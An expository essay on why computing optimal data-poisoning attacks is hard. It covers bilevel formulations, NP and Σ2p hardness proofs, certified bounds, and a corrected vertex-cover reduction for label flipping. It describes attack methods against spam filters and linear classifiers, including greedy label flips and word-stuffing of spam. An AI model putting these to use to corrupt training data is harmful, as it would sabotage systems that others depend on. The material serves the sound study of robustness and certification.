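# Why optimal data poisoning is hard to compute, and what that means for reported attack strengths

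## Data poisoning as an optimization problem with training inside it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning system's training examples, without touching its software, so that ordinary training produces a model that errs in a way the attacker wants. This is possible wherever outsiders supply the data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe developers who collect training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that when a system learns from its own users, an attacker can supply data just by opening an account.

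A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, and it learns partly from messages that users have marked as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly mark masses of their own spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, and he counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another filter, SpamBayes, useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. An attacker can do this by filling messages that will be labeled spam with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter later scores legitimate mail as spam.

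So 1% was enough for that attack. To know whether a cleverer attacker could have succeeded with 0.1%, we have to find the best attack, which is an optimization problem.

### The program in symbols

Write $D_0$ for the clean training set, a list of $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. For an email, $x_i$ is a row of numbers called features (how often each word occurs, say) and $y_i$ is the label, $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The attacker replaces $D_0$ with a poisoned set $D$. The victim trains on $D$ and gets a model with parameters $w_D$. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, cast such attacks in general as a bilevel program, an optimization problem in which some of the variables must solve a second optimization problem. In a simplified form:

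$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{D}_B} \; F(w_D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_D \in \arg\min_{w} L(w; D)$$

The part after "subject to" is the inner problem, the victim's training, which finds the parameters $w$ with the smallest training loss $L$ on the poisoned data. The part before it is the outer problem, in which the attacker chooses $D$ to maximize the damage $F$. $F$ might be the error rate on clean email, or the loss on one message the attacker wants to get through. The set $\mathcal{D}_B$ contains every dataset the attacker could produce within the budget $B$, for instance every dataset that differs from $D_0$ in at most $B$ examples. Mei and Zhu also allow the objective to include a term that penalizes the attacker's effort, either in place of a hard limit or alongside one.

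The attacker can change $w$ only by changing the data, so it is useful to write the damage as a function of the data alone, $V(D) = F(w_D)$, called the value function. Each evaluation of $V$ requires training a model.

In a toy example, the model is a single number $w$, and training chooses the $w$ with the smallest total squared distance to the data, so $w$ is the average of the data. The clean data are 1, 2 and 3, so clean training gives 2. The attacker may add one number $z$ between 0 and 10 and wants to push $w$ as far from 2 as possible. Training on all four numbers gives $w = (6+z)/4$, so the value function is $V(z) = |z-2|/4$. The attacker's best choice is $z = 10$, which does damage 2.

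In this toy example, the damage at $z = 0$ is 0.5, and every small step away from 0 lowers it. So $z = 0$ is a local optimum, because it beats all its neighbours. The global optimum, which beats every permitted alternative, is $z = 10$. An attacker who starts at $z = 1$ and keeps moving in whichever direction increases the damage will stop at 0, with a quarter of the maximum damage. Such a search is a heuristic, meaning that it returns a valid attack but doesn't guarantee that the attack is the best one. Goldblum and colleagues regard the other families of poisoning methods in their survey as heuristics for the bilevel problem in this sense.

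Here training has a formula, and $V$ fits on one line. The victims that matter rarely allow that. Among the simplest is the support vector machine (SVM), which draws a straight boundary between two classes and predicts $\text{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$, where $b$ shifts the boundary. The margin of an example is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, positive when the model gets the example right and larger the further the example lies on the correct side. The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$. An example with margin 2 costs nothing, one with margin 0.4 costs 0.6, and a misclassified one with margin $-1$ costs 2. Training minimizes

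$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)\big),$$

where the constant $C$ sets how much the errors count against the preference for small weights. Logistic regression also draws a straight boundary but uses a smooth loss that never quite reaches zero.

The formulation assumes that training has a unique solution. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) shows that this holds for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If several models tie for the lowest loss, $V(D)$ is undefined until we specify which one the victim gets. For neural networks, the $\arg\min$ is an idealization in any case, and some attacks replace it with a few steps of gradient descent.

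### Adding points, altering features, flipping labels

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs, or both, and puts wholly fabricated examples in the last group. Sorting attacks by what the attacker gets to choose is more convenient for the mathematics.

In one version of the problem, the attacker adds new examples and leaves the existing data unchanged. Steinhardt and colleagues study this version, with a budget of $\epsilon n$ added points, because real systems collect new reviews and feedback all the time, whereas changing old records would first require a break-in. Costa and colleagues fix the labels of the added points in advance and let the attacker choose only their features, each between 0 and 1.

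An attacker who alters features changes the numbers in existing examples but keeps the labels. Mei and Zhu used this attack on an SVM that predicts the quality of 1,600 wines from 11 measurements, to make alcohol look like the only measurement that matters.

Flipping labels means changing some $+1$s to $-1$s or the reverse. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) again formulates the choice of $p$ examples to flip as a bilevel program. To choose them, it uses a greedy heuristic that flips the single most harmful label, retrains the model, and repeats.

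Features vary continuously, so an attacker can compute the direction in which a small change would help and move that way, as Mei and Zhu do. Their method needs a differentiable set of choices, which discrete labels don't provide, and they left label attacks for later work. An attacker who can flip 10 of 1,000 labels has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ options, and scoring each one takes a training run.

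### Easy to check, hard to find

A problem with a huge number of options can still be easy if a clever method goes straight to the best one. Complexity theory studies when such methods exist. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example. Four hundred students want a hundred dormitory places, and the Dean has a list of pairs who must not both get in. Checking a proposed hundred names is tedious but easy, since there are only 4,950 pairs to look up. But the possible selections outnumber the atoms in the known universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that always finds a valid one.

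NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can quickly solve. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. No one has found such a method or proved that none exists.

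Poisoning becomes a yes-or-no problem if one asks whether any dataset within the budget does at least $t$ damage. When training is fast, one can quickly check a candidate dataset by training on it, measuring the damage, and comparing it with $t$, as in the dormitory example.

Some problems belong to a higher level of complexity. Suppose the Dean asks whether adding fifty pairs to the list could make *every* selection of a hundred students impossible. Checking a proposed set of fifty pairs means ruling out all selections, which is itself a hard search. Questions of this form (does a choice exist that defeats every possible reply?) make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, and a problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard if it is at least as hard as all of them. Bilevel programs often take this form, because one party moves and the other then optimizes. Poisoning can fall into this class when training is itself a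 hard search, since then even scoring a finished attack is hard.

Mei and Zhu remark that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) calls its own attack problem strongly NP-hard, which means hard even when all the numbers involved are small. Hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, so a particular dataset may be much easier. Special cases of a hard problem can also be easy. In an example from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), when $C$ is small enough, an SVM's prediction on a test point reduces to the sign of a sum with one term per training label. Greedily flipping the labels with the largest contributions until the sign changes then uses the fewest possible flips.

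### Which way a bound points

Even when nobody can compute the worst case, it can be bounded from above and below. Let $V^*$ be the largest damage possible within the budget. Any attack $D$ within the budget does damage $V(D) \le V^*$, because $V^*$ is the maximum over all such attacks. The damage from an attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, provided that the attack respects the budget and the damage is measured on a model actually trained on the poisoned data. When Steinhardt and colleagues added 3% of poisoned data to a set of film reviews, test error rose from 12% to 23%, so the worst-case test error at that budget is at least 23%. The attack alone does not show whether the worst case is higher.

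A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can push the error above some number $U$. Failed attacks can't establish such a bound, however many there are, because an untried attack may do better. Steinhardt and colleagues tested attacks on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, against an idealized defence that knows the true centre of each class and discards points far from it. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data. Their certified upper bound was 7%. It is approximate because it assumes that test error stays close to training error and that the defence discards nothing important from the clean data.

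Certificates often come from a relaxation, an easier problem made by loosening the constraints. Loosening can only give the attacker more options, so the optimum of the relaxed problem is at least $V^*$. Costa and colleagues deliberately relax a problem on breast-cancer biopsy data, whose features are whole-number scores from 1 to 10, by letting the attacker use any value in that range. The optimum of the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do with whole-number scores. However, a poisoned record with a score of 6.3 is not a valid attack on a system that accepts only whole scores, so the damage it does is not a lower bound for that system.

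The gap is the distance between the best attack found and the best upper bound. In the same group's test on data about forged banknotes, with added points equal to 5% of the training set, the best attack raised the total loss on the clean data to 210.0. A formula that needs no search caps that loss at 300.1. A global solver, which repeatedly splits the problem into pieces and bounds each with a relaxation, lowered the cap to 248.6, apart from a small numerical restriction on one set of variables. The true worst case could therefore equal the best attack found or exceed it by up to about 18%. The group ran the global solver 128 times across eight datasets, for up to an hour each time, and the gap never closed.

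A bound on an attack's damage applies only to the damage measure used in the outer problem. Costa and colleagues modeled an attacker who maximizes loss. On a spam dataset, the loss reached by their local attacks rose from about 908 to 998 as the budget went from 5% to 20%, but the drop in test accuracy stayed at about 26 or 27 percentage points.

The bounds reverse when the question is how few changes an attacker needs. Let $r$ be the smallest number of flipped labels that achieves some goal. An attack that succeeds with 40 flips shows that $r$ is at most 40, so a found attack now gives an upper bound, and a lower bound needs a proof that no smaller set works. In Mei and Zhu's wine experiment, a naive attack reached the goal with an effort of 515 (on a scale that grows with the squared size of the changes), and the bilevel method reached it with 370. Someone who knew only the naive attack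 would have overestimated the effort needed. Overlooking an attack can also make the reported damage too low, and both errors make the system look safer than it is.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, compute upper and lower bounds on $r$ for label flips that push one chosen test point into the wrong class. Finding $r$ exactly is NP-complete in their setting. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the wrong label, train a linear classifier, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Flipping those labels is a valid solution, so $r$ is at most that count. For the lower bound, they split the training set into separate parts, solve each part exactly, and add up the answers. This works because a classifier that fits the whole altered set also fits each part, so any solution flips at least the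 minimum number of labels in every part.

On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the upper bound averaged 2,542 flips per test point and the lower bound 87, a factor of about 29. Gupta and colleagues count a set of flips as sufficient if *some* linear classifier fits the altered labels and misclassifies the test point. Their definition has no inner problem, so the victim's training may not produce that classifier. When they trained victims on census data poisoned in this way, the victims assigned the test point to the attacker's class only about a third of the time.

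Several kinds of evidence bear on how far apart the two sides are and why the gap is hard to close: complexity proofs, small cases worked by hand, exact solutions of small instances, experiments that compare attacks, and certificates.

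## Complexity proofs for bilevel programs in general

Hardness proofs for bilevel programs go back to 1985. Each covers a class of programs, and the classes differ in whether the two problems may include nonlinear functions or integer variables. A proof for a narrow class is stronger because it also applies to every wider class that contains it. Researchers call the party who solves the outer problem the leader and the party who solves the inner problem the follower. In poisoning, these are the attacker and the victim.

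### Linear programs at both levels

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve single linear programs quickly, but bilevel programs with a linear program at each level are NP-hard. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, credit Jeroslow with the first proof, in *The Polynomial Hierarchy and a Simple Model for Competitive Analysis* (1985). Ben-Ayed and Blair gave a second proof in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming* (1990).

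These proofs are reductions, which translate every instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new one. The hard problem here is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or not b" can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. A simplified version of Sugishita and Carvalho's reduction fits on a page.

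Take the four clauses "a or b", "not a or b", "a or not b" and "not a or not b". Nobody can satisfy all of them, because each of the four ways to set a and b breaks one clause. To turn the formula into a linear program, let $a$ and $b$ be numbers between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and write "not a" as $1-a$. Then let $z$ be a number between 0 and 1 that may not exceed the sum of any clause:

$$z \le a+b,\quad z \le (1-a)+b,\quad z \le a+(1-b),\quad z \le (1-a)+(1-b).$$

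If $a$ and $b$ had to be 0 or 1, the largest possible $z$ would be 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for any other, because an unsatisfied clause sums to 0. But a linear program cannot require variables to be whole numbers. Setting $a = b = \tfrac12$ makes every clause sum to 1, so the program returns $z = 1$ for an unsatisfiable formula.

An inner problem can supply the missing demand. Let the follower choose two more numbers, $v_a$ and $v_b$, to minimize $v_a + v_b$ subject to

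$$v_a \ge a - \tfrac12,\quad v_a \ge \tfrac12 - a,\quad v_b \ge b - \tfrac12,\quad v_b \ge \tfrac12 - b.$$

The smallest permitted $v_a$ is $|a - \tfrac12|$, which equals $\tfrac12$ when $a$ is 0 or 1 and is smaller for anything in between. The leader, who chooses $a$, $b$ and $z$, now maximizes

$$z - (\tfrac12 - v_a) - (\tfrac12 - v_b).$$

Each bracket is a penalty for a fractional value. At $a = b = \tfrac12$ the leader gets $z = 1$ and penalties of 1, for a total of 0. Rounding $a$ to the nearest whole number lowers $z$ by at most $\tfrac12 - v_a$, which equals the penalty it removes. Fractional values therefore never help, and the optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. The construction depends on the follower choosing $v_a$ and $v_b$ to optimize his own objective, because the leader would make them large to avoid the penalties.

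The same translation works for any formula and takes little time, so a fast method for bilevel linear programs would also solve satisfiability quickly. A fast approximate method would be enough if it always came within 0.4 of the optimum, because it could distinguish an optimum of 1 from an optimum of 0. Sugishita and Carvalho make this point about their own construction. The leader here wants $v_a + v_b$ to be large and the follower wants it to be small, so their objectives are directly opposed on the only thing the follower controls. Hansen and colleagues had already shown that this special case is NP-hard.

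*Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2023) settled how hard the linear case is. The follower always has a best reply at a corner of his feasible region, and a list of the constraints that hold with equality identifies that corner. Given the right list, the bilevel problem reduces to one ordinary linear program. The list therefore serves as a short, checkable proof, which puts the problem in NP. Since bilevel linear programming is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete. The hardness comes only from having to choose the list, and with $m$ inner constraints there may be up to $2^m$ lists to consider. Existing exact solvers search such combinations by branching, and *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) concludes that one can't really do better unless P equals NP.

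### A quadratic inner problem

Training is rarely a linear program. SVM training, for example, is a quadratic program because its objective contains the squared length of the weight vector. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, cite Bard's 1991 result that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when the outer problem is linear and the inner problem is quadratic.

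The satisfiability example remains hard even when the inner objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If the follower minimizes $v_a^2 + v_b^2$ instead of $v_a + v_b$, the inner objective is strongly convex and the follower has exactly one best reply. The constraints haven't changed, so the smallest permitted values are still $|a - \tfrac12|$ and $|b - \tfrac12|$, and the rest of the argument applies unchanged.

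### Recognizing a local optimum

An attacker who gives up on finding the global optimum might settle for a local one, but for bilevel linear programs in general, even checking whether a point is a local optimum is NP-hard. Sugishita and Carvalho attribute the proof to *Descent approaches for quadratic bilevel programming* (Vicente, Savard and Júdice, 1994).

Checking for a local optimum can be hard, even though it only involves looking at nearby points, because many inner constraints may hold with equality at the same point. A small step then moves the follower's reply along one of a huge number of linear pieces, depending on the step's direction. Confirming a local optimum requires ruling out an improvement on all of them. A search on a program of this kind may therefore stop finding improvements even when some small change would still help.

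### One outer variable

The leader in the satisfiability example chooses one number per logical variable, but the problem can be hard even when she chooses only one number. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that bilevel linear programming stays NP-complete with one outer variable between 0 and 1, no outer constraints, and every inner variable also between 0 and 1.

Their trick is to pack all the true-or-false values into the digits of one number $\theta$, written in base 3 with the digits 0 and 2 only. For the values 1, 0, 1 the leader chooses

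$$\theta = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{0}{9} + \tfrac{2}{27} = \tfrac{20}{27}.$$

The follower's linear program recovers the values 1, 0 and 1 from the single number $\tfrac{20}{27}$. Since $\tfrac{20}{27}$ lies in the top third of the interval from 0 to 1, the first value is 1. Stretching that third to full length moves the number to $3 \cdot \tfrac{20}{27} - 2 = \tfrac{2}{9}$, which is in the bottom third, so the second value is 0. Stretching again gives $\tfrac{2}{3}$, at the edge of the top third, so the third value is 1. The middle third is needed because the follower's reply changes continuously with $\theta$, so a value can't jump from 0 to 1 without passing through the numbers in between. A fine like the one in the example keeps the leader out of the middle third.

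With 30 logical variables, $\theta$ has about a billion separate intervals that avoid the penalty, one for each assignment. The value function is continuous and piecewise linear in a single variable, but its best point can still be hard to find among a billion others. Deciding whether a proposed solution is globally optimal is coNP-complete. A better point quickly disproves optimality, but no form of short proof is known that can confirm optimality in every case.

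Local optima are manageable here because a single number can only increase or decrease. Sugishita and Carvalho find one in polynomial time by computing the slope on both sides of the midpoint of an interval, keeping the half that must contain a local optimum, and repeating. The billion-stretch graph shows that a local optimum may be of little use.

Their hardness proof also holds under both conventions for ties. When several replies are equally good for the follower, the optimistic convention assumes the follower picks the one best for the leader, and the pessimistic convention assumes the one worst for the leader. According to *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020), finding a pessimistic solution is NP-hard even when an optimistic solution is already known.

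### Whole-number variables

Label flips are whole-number choices. If the follower's variables are whole numbers too, the problem can move up a level in the polynomial hierarchy. Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel linear programs whose variables are all 0 or 1 are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The case of arbitrary whole numbers stayed open for over 40 years, until Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) proved that it is also $\Sigma_2^p$-complete in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*. Hardness already followed from Jeroslow's result, but they still had to show that the problem lies in $\Sigma_2^p$, because with unbounded whole numbers the optimal solutions might have been too long to write down in polynomial time.

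The hardness proof again starts from a logical formula, but now splits its variables into two groups. The leader sets the first group, trying to make the formula impossible to satisfy, and the follower then sets the second group, trying to satisfy it. The question of whether the leader can succeed has the same form as the Dean's question about the fifty pairs, and checking even one of her choices means solving a satisfiability problem.

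Sugishita and Carvalho also work out what happens when one side has only a fixed number of variables, however large the rest of the program grows:

| Type of variables | No restriction | Fixed number of outer variables | Fixed number of inner variables | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| 0 or 1 | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\Delta_2^p$-complete | NP-complete | P |
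| Any whole number | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete | P |

$\Delta_2^p$ contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly with a subroutine for answering NP questions. The 0-or-1 row drops to this class because a leader with five binary variables, for example, has only 32 options, and a computer can check each one. A single unrestricted whole number has no such limit and can encode any number of binary choices.

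Limiting the leader's variables does little in the other two rows, but limiting the follower's lowers the complexity in all three. Sugishita and Carvalho add that the decision problem is in NP whenever some easily checked structure makes the inner problem solvable in polynomial time. Label flipping against an SVM has such an inner problem, because the victim adjusts continuous weights by solving a convex problem. A convex objective isn't enough if the inner variables are integers. *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) proves that the pessimistic version with convex quadratic objectives and integer variables is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

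### Which value functions are possible

In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) study what shapes the value function can take when the functions at both levels are as well-behaved as possible.

Reducing one of their constructions to one variable at each level gives the smallest example of what can go wrong. The leader chooses a number $x$, and the follower chooses $t$ to minimize $(1 - tx)^2$. The outer value is $1 - tx$. Both functions are polynomials, and the inner one is convex in $t$ for each fixed $x$.

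If $x \neq 0$, the follower sets $t = 1/x$, which makes both the follower's loss and the outer value 0. If $x = 0$, the follower's loss is $(1 - 0)^2 = 1$ for every $t$, so all values of $t$ tie, and the outer value is 1 whichever one the follower picks. The value function is therefore 0 everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it is 1.

A leader who wants to maximize this function has to choose exactly 0. At $x = 0.001$ the follower replies with $t = 1000$ and she gets nothing. The slope is 0 at every other point, so gradient-based search has no direction to follow, and random guesses will almost surely miss. The inner problem is also ordinary least-squares regression with one weight $t$ and one training example, whose feature is $x$ and whose label is 1. The model fits the example perfectly unless the feature is exactly 0, in which case the model can't learn anything from the example.

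The jump occurs because the follower's reply grows without bound as $x$ approaches 0. If $|t|$ is capped at 1,000, the outer value near 0 becomes $1 - 1000|x|$, a continuous spike 0.002 wide at its base.

Much stranger graphs are possible if the functions are smooth but not necessarily polynomial. Bolte and colleagues prove that every lower semicontinuous function with a closed domain is the value function of some bilevel program with infinitely differentiable functions at both levels. A function is lower semicontinuous if its value at a point never exceeds the limit of the values around it, so it may jump, but it must take the lower value at the jump. (The spike at $x = 0$ violates this and comes from their separate result on polynomials.) In their theorem the leader minimizes. For a leader who maximizes, as an attacker does, the signs flip and the function must take the higher value at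 a jump.

To prove this, suppose we want the value function to be $f$. The points on or above the graph of $f$ form a closed set, and by a theorem of Whitney some smooth function $h$ is zero on exactly that set. The follower chooses a number $y$ to minimize $h(x, y)^2$, and every $y \ge f(x)$ achieves the minimum of 0. The leader minimizes $y$, and the optimistic convention gives her the smallest of these tied values, which is $f(x)$. Two more inner variables handle the points where $f$ has no finite value by leaving the follower with no best reply there.

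So the graph of $f$ can be a curve that is continuous everywhere but has no slope at any point, like Weierstrass's function, even when the two functions that generate it are smooth. Bolte and colleagues warn that any method resembling gradient descent on the value function may then meet insurmountable difficulties.

Requiring the functions in a bilevel program to be polynomials restricts its possible value functions, but not enough to make the problem easy. If the inner variables are unbounded, the value function can be any semi-algebraic function, meaning one whose graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. If the inner variables range over a bounded box, the possible value functions are exactly the semi-algebraic ones that are lower semicontinuous and bounded on every bounded region.

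### A polynomial program one level above NP

Bolte and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the optimum of a polynomial bilevel program lies below a given number is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, even for polynomials of degree at most five and inner variables confined to a bounded box. They start from the problem of deciding whether an interval contains a whole number that is not the sum of any selection from a given list of whole numbers. For the list 1, 2, 5, the answer is yes for the interval from 2 to 5, because no selection adds up to 4, and no for the interval from 5 to 8.

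In the bilevel version, the leader names a target $S$ in the interval by choosing its binary digits, and the follower tries to hit it. He chooses a number $t_i$ between 0 and 1 for each entry $q_i$ of the list, and minimizes

$$H = \sum_i \big(t_i(1 - t_i)\big)^2 + \Big(S - \sum_i t_i q_i\Big)^2.$$

The first sum is 0 only if every $t_i$ is 0 or 1, meaning each entry is either in the selection or out of it. The second term is 0 only if the selection adds up to $S$. The leader minimizes $-H$, so she gets a value below 0 exactly when she can choose a target that the follower's selection can't add up to. If she uses fractional digits, one more inner variable makes her value 1, which is worse than any value she can get with whole digits.

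The proof needs the optimistic convention, and Bolte and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over to the pessimistic one. It also needs the follower's problem to be nonconvex, because it uses $(t(1-t))^2$, which has two separate minima, at 0 and 1.

### What a convex inner problem changes

If the follower's problem is convex, every local minimum is global, so under mild conditions an algorithm can quickly find the follower's best reply and use it to evaluate the leader's choice. This usually lowers the bilevel problem's complexity from $\Sigma_2^p$ to NP. The problem is still NP-hard in general, because linear programs are convex and bilevel linear programming is NP-complete.

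The value function can also have jumps, even if the follower's choices are bounded. For example, if the follower chooses $s$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xs$, and the outer value is $s$, then the value function is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. Bolte and colleagues show that polynomial programs with a convex inner problem over an unbounded box can represent every piecewise polynomial function, with any number of jumps. With a bounded box, they can represent all the lower semicontinuous ones. It is unknown whether convexity reduces expressive power in the box-constrained case. It doesn't if the follower's choices may form any bounded, closed, convex set with a semi-algebraic description, since the possible value functions are then the same as for a nonconvex follower with a bounded box. That result relies on a set that nobody knows how to write down efficiently, which is why the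 $\Sigma_2^p$-hardness proof doesn't extend to convex inner problems.

Strong convexity does more. In the smooth setting without inner constraints, the follower's single best reply varies smoothly with the leader's choice. Adding a penalty $\lambda t^2$ to the one-variable example, as ridge regression does, gives the reply $t = x/(x^2 + \lambda)$ and the outer value

$$1 - tx = \frac{\lambda}{x^2 + \lambda}.$$

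The isolated point at $x = 0$ has become a smooth bump of height 1. For $\lambda = 0.0001$, the bump falls to half its height at $x = 0.01$, and at $x = 1$ the value is about 0.0001 with a slope of about $-0.0002$. The function now has a gradient that points the right way, but it is still nonconvex and nearly flat over most of its range.

### From a class to a problem inside it

None of these theorems shows that a particular problem in the class is hard. Suppose the attacker in the averaging example wants the highest possible average. The outer objective is then linear and the inner one quadratic, so this problem belongs to the class that Bard proved NP-hard, but the answer is obviously $z = 10$.

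Mehra and Hamm list data poisoning among the applications of bilevel optimization and cite Bard's theorem as a challenge for the field. The theorem is good evidence that no general-purpose bilevel solver will be fast on every input. It doesn't settle whether poisoning a particular kind of model is hard, because poisoning problems have structure that a specialized solver might exploit. *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) argues that the complexity of a multilevel problem may depend on the structure that its objective function induces, as well as on which solutions are feasible. A hardness proof for one training loss or one measure of damage may therefore fail for another.

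In the satisfiability reduction, the inner problem can be chosen freely. The one used, minimizing $v_a + v_b$ subject to a few linear constraints, doesn't correspond to training any model. In poisoning, the victim's loss function is given, so a hardness proof has to encode the formula in a dataset.

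## Complexity proofs for poisoning, and the cases that are easy

Gupta and colleagues prove that finding $r$ is NP-complete by encoding a graph in a dataset. Here $r$ is the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier $\text{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$ fits every training label and gives one test point, the target, the label the attacker wants. For some targets $r$ is very small. Among images of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that a linear classifier can label as a 4 after an attacker flips two of the 1,404 training labels.

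Membership in NP is the simpler half of the proof. A list of label flips can be verified by counting them and checking whether a classifier fits the altered labels. Gupta and colleagues suggest Gaussian elimination for this check, but that method solves equations, and the conditions here are inequalities. Linear programming handles inequalities and also runs in polynomial time, so their conclusion stands.

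### Vertex cover as a dataset

A graph is a set of vertices and a set of edges, where each edge joins two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The smallest vertex cover of a triangle has 2 vertices, because any single vertex is not an end of the opposite edge.

Gupta and colleagues turn the triangle into training examples with four features, one for each vertex and one extra:

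| Example | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | $-1$ |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | $-1$ |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | $-1$ |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | $+1$ |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | $+1$ |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | $+1$ |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 1) | attacker wants $-1$ |

Suppose for now that the classifier has no intercept, so $b = 0$. If the attacker doesn't flip the label of vertex $i$, that label forces $w_i < 0$. The attacker's goal for the target forces $w_4 < 0$. The original label of the edge between $i$ and $j$ requires $w_i + w_j + w_4 \ge 0$, which is impossible if neither vertex label is flipped, because all three weights are then negative. So for every edge, the attacker must flip either the edge's own label or the label of at least one end. Flipping an end is never worse, since the same flip may also cover other edges. Some smallest attack therefore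 flips only vertex labels, and those vertices form a vertex cover.

In the triangle, one flip covers at most two edges, so the attacker needs two flips. Flipping vertices 1 and 2 is enough, because $w = (3, 3, -1, -1)$ then gives those vertices a score of 3, vertex 3 a score of $-1$, the edges scores of 5, 1 and 1, and the target a score of $-1$. The same choice of weights (3 for vertices in the cover, $-1$ for everything else) works for any graph. A fast method for finding $r$ would therefore find the smallest vertex cover.

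### The missing intercept

Gupta and colleagues' definition of a linear classifier includes the intercept $b$, but their proof loses it. They correctly derive $w_4 + b < 0$ from the target, then assume that an unflipped vertex gives $w_i < 0$, when it only gives $w_i + b < 0$. The difference matters, because with an intercept the triangle needs no flips at all. Take the classifier

$$\text{sign}\big(4(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) - 10\big).$$

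The vertex examples and the target each have a single 1 among their features, so they score $-6$. The edge examples have three 1s and score 2. The classifier therefore gets all six training labels right and labels the target $-1$, as the attacker wanted. The same classifier works for every graph, so $r$ is always 0, regardless of the graph's covers.

To repair the proof, we have to keep the attacker from using a negative $b$. Suppose that an edge and both its ends keep their labels. Adding the three inequalities for the ends and the target gives $w_i + w_j + w_4 < -3b$, and the edge requires $w_i + w_j + w_4 \ge -b$. Both can hold only if $b < 0$. The repair adds a training example with every feature 0 and label $+1$. Its score is $b$, so fitting it requires $b \ge 0$.

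One such example isn't enough, since the attacker could flip that one label and then use the classifier above. For a graph with $n$ vertices, $n$ copies are enough. The copies are identical, so the attacker has to flip all of them or none. Flipping all of them takes $n$ flips, the same number as flipping every vertex, which always gives a cover. So $r$ is again the size of the smallest cover. The earlier weights still work with $b = \tfrac12$, since the origin scores $\tfrac12$, every edge scores at least 1.5, and the target scores $-\tfrac12$.

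If the dataset may not contain repeated examples, $n$ extra features can replace them. For each extra feature, we add two points labeled $+1$, one with $+1$ in that feature and one with $-1$, and zeros elsewhere. Fitting both points forces $b \ge 0$, so an attacker who wants a negative $b$ has to flip at least one label in each of the $n$ pairs. Gupta and colleagues' theorem is therefore true, although the printed proof covers only classifiers without an intercept.

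### Fitting as many labels as possible

The theorem also follows from a much older result about minimizing disagreements for halfspaces, which means finding the linear classifier that gets the fewest training labels wrong. (A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary.) This is the poisoning problem without the target. The target can be added back by giving it a feature of its own. If every training example has 0 for this new feature, and the target has 1 for it and 0 for all the others, then the new weight affects only the target's score. A classifier can therefore give the target any label without changing its other predictions, so the minimum number of label flips equals the minimum number of disagreements.

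*Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits Johnson and Preparata (1978) with proving that the disagreement problem is NP-hard. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) traces the result to Karp's earlier paper on NP-complete problems.

The connection also works in the other direction. If we add $m+1$ copies of the target, with the attacker's label, to $m$ training examples, any classifier that gives the target a different label makes at least $m+1$ errors. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore gives the target the attacker's label, and it makes exactly $r$ errors on the original examples. Gupta and colleagues compute their upper bound from the same enlarged dataset, but train with an ordinary loss that only approximates the error count.

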